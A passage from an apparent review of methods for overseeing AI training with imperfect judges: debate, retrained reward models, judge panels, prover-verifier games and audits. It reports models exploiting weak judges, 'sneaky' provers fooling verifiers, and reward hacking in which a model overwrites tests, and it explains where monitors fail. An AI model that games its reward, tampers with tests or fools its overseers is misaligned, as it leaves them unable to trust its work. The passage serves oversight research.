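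A consultant at zero power can't choose its squares, so it names the answer the judge would score highest on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four. It does well because a few misleading sets barely affect this average. A consultant at full power looks for those sets, but the opponent in a debate makes them harder to reach. Averaging the judge's scores had also helped in Arcadia Alignment's tests.

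The researchers then retrained the judge throughout the game, using the true labels and the squares the players had chosen against it. Debate and consultancy now performed about equally. On handwritten digits, with a judge that could see the named answer, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. On a harder set of clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. Debates in which the players took turns revealing single squares did worse, and the researchers found no clear explanation for this.

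This suggests that debate had helped the frozen judge mainly by restraining a player that would otherwise have exploited it. According to the theory, an opponent should also let a limited judge settle harder questions, and that advantage should survive retraining. But it was unlikely to appear in this experiment, because the judge lacked evidence rather than time to think, and in the main tests the players couldn't explain anything in words. Random squares also tend to favour the right answer, while random lines from a book might not.

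Retraining can also fail if the judge learns to predict the wrong thing. The researchers trained judges only to predict whether the named answer was correct. With ten possible answers, ten of the 13 judges left the players at about 10% accuracy, no better than chance, even as the judges' training loss kept falling. When nine answers in ten are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is usually right, but it doesn't reward the players for improving.

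In 2023, Anthropic trained a judge alongside language-model debaters. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes how versions of Claude 2 debated questions about stories the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The debaters learned to persuade the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, which learned from the same answers but never saw the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading arguments better. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

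Developers who use RLHF can retrain the reward model between rounds, using fresh preferences about the policy's latest outputs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds with small open models, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at large distances. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained at the end.

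The best results came from training each new reward model on all the preferences so far and restarting the policy from its original version. Each round then needs new labels, a larger training set and a fresh policy. Continuing from the previous policy took fewer resources but worked badly, since a policy that had already overoptimised often didn't recover. These results complicate the earlier calculation by Gao and colleagues, which assumed that the gains from successive rounds would add up. The calculation may still hold if developers stop each round before the policy overoptimises, but they would again need to know when to stop.

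### Adding more judges

A wrong answer that fools one judge might not fool three, provided that they make different mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, give a formula for how much a panel averages out its members' errors. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, then

variance of the panel's error = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

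The errors of a judge with a 10% error rate have a variance of 0.09. Averaging three such judges reduces the variance to 0.03 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.084 if the correlation between their errors is 0.9. At that correlation, adding more judges can't reduce the variance below 0.081.

Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from their five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and cost three times as much. These judges could see a reference answer, which a judge used in training usually can't.

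Larger and more varied panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

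Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. But better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when the weighting could use the correct answers. People's errors were more independent than the models' by the same measure, which fits Carro and colleagues' finding that voting helped human judges more reliably than it helped models.

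Using more accurate models doesn't stop a panel's members from sharing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), more capable judges did not help juries either, and no jury clearly beat its best member on any of seven sets of ratings. Training a policy on a panel's approval would make shared errors more harmful, because the policy gains the most reward from errors that all the members share. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore treats agreement as suspicious in some cases, and sends a panel's riskiest approvals to be checked against evidence.

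### Making solutions easier to check

Developers can instead train the policy to write solutions that a weak judge can check. In a prover–verifier game, a prover writes solutions and a smaller verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a pair on grade-school maths problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

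The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with wrong ones when its role is "sneaky". After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, including the wrong ones that fooled earlier verifiers. Unlike the critic in a debate, which replies to an opponent, the sneaky prover only supplies difficult examples, and the verifier learns from an answer key which ones are wrong.

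Over several rounds, fooling the verifier took more training, and the remaining errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. Solutions from a model trained only to be correct became hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct more often. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder to judge, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

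The two roles seem to matter. In another version, the researchers trained the prover only to convince the verifier, continued until its accuracy collapsed, and then trained the verifier on the failures. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, though this test also had design flaws.

The model trained to write clear solutions was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to be correct, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover–verifier game.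 The ordinary game may have scored lower partly because its prover couldn't reason privately before writing.

Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also counted a translation as faithful if it gave the same final answer as the solver, so a reader may get a clear argument for the answer without learning how the solver reached it.

### Checking some verdicts against the truth

When checking every answer is too expensive, developers can check a sample. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then uses these rates to correct the judge's verdicts on a larger unlabelled set. These rates go out of date during training. In the introduction's example, approval could rise from 60% to 70% because more answers were right or because the judge accepted more wrong ones. A correction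 based on the old rates would attribute the whole rise to more right answers, so developers need new labels as the policy changes.

Spot checks can also change what the policy learns. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) corrected the reward whenever an audit found an error. In one set of runs with a language model, auditing every answer led to 98.4% correctness and a 1.2% share of hacks, while auditing a quarter of the answers led to 96.1% correctness and a 3.4% share of hacks.

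*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) found that a small amount of auditing was enough to suppress hacking if it targeted the answers where an undetected hack would gain most. The models were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. When only one of eight answers passes a weak check, it gets about 2.6 times the boost it would get if four had passed, so the method first audits the groups with the fewest passes. It also penalises caught hacks, scoring them −1 if a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The tests used small models and only 40 training steps each, so they can't show whether hacking would return later.

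The penalty matters because removing hacks from the training data doesn't teach the policy to avoid them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used perfect labels to remove every hacked solution, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. It counted a solution as a hack only if the model overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Correct solutions that overwrote the tests stayed in the data, so training kept reinforcing overwriting them. Penalties also worked better than instructions alone in the Old Bailey experiment.

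### When the policy is much stronger than the judge

Panels of similar models offer little protection against a much stronger policy, because it can search for the errors they share. Retraining the judge helps only if somebody can still label the new outputs correctly. The retraining experiments all used an answer key or a gold model. People who can't recognise the policy's errors would label some outputs wrongly, and the judge would learn from those labels.

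Training for clarity may work even when the verifier is much weaker than the prover, but only up to a point. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the method worked with verifiers whose initial training used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computing power as the prover's. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers suspect that these limits are real but can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the failures.

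Debate has one advantage here, because the critic can improve along with the policy. But the critic needs restraints too, and Kenton and colleagues call for ones less restrictive than the word limit they used. Elasky and colleagues describe debate as a targeted tool for tasks with checkable answers, not a complete safety mechanism. The judge still has to recognise which of the critic's objections are sound, however strong the critic is.

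A quantilizer's limit on harm depends on how safe the starting model's ordinary outputs are, not on the judge's ability. But a quantilizer gives up most of what a stronger policy could add. KL penalties and early stopping also give up some of the possible gain, and they don't provide the same guarantee.

Mechanical checks, where they exist, withstand optimisation best. A formal proof checker doesn't become more likely to accept an invalid proof as the policy improves, provided the policy can't tamper with it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one extension of this idea, Self-Proving Models, in which a model must convince a fixed verifier of each answer through a series of exchanges. The designers specify the verifier by hand so that its protection against wrong answers holds for every possible prover.

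For tasks without such a verifier, developers still need people with enough time and expertise to check some of the work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 10,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 5,000 with such a judge.
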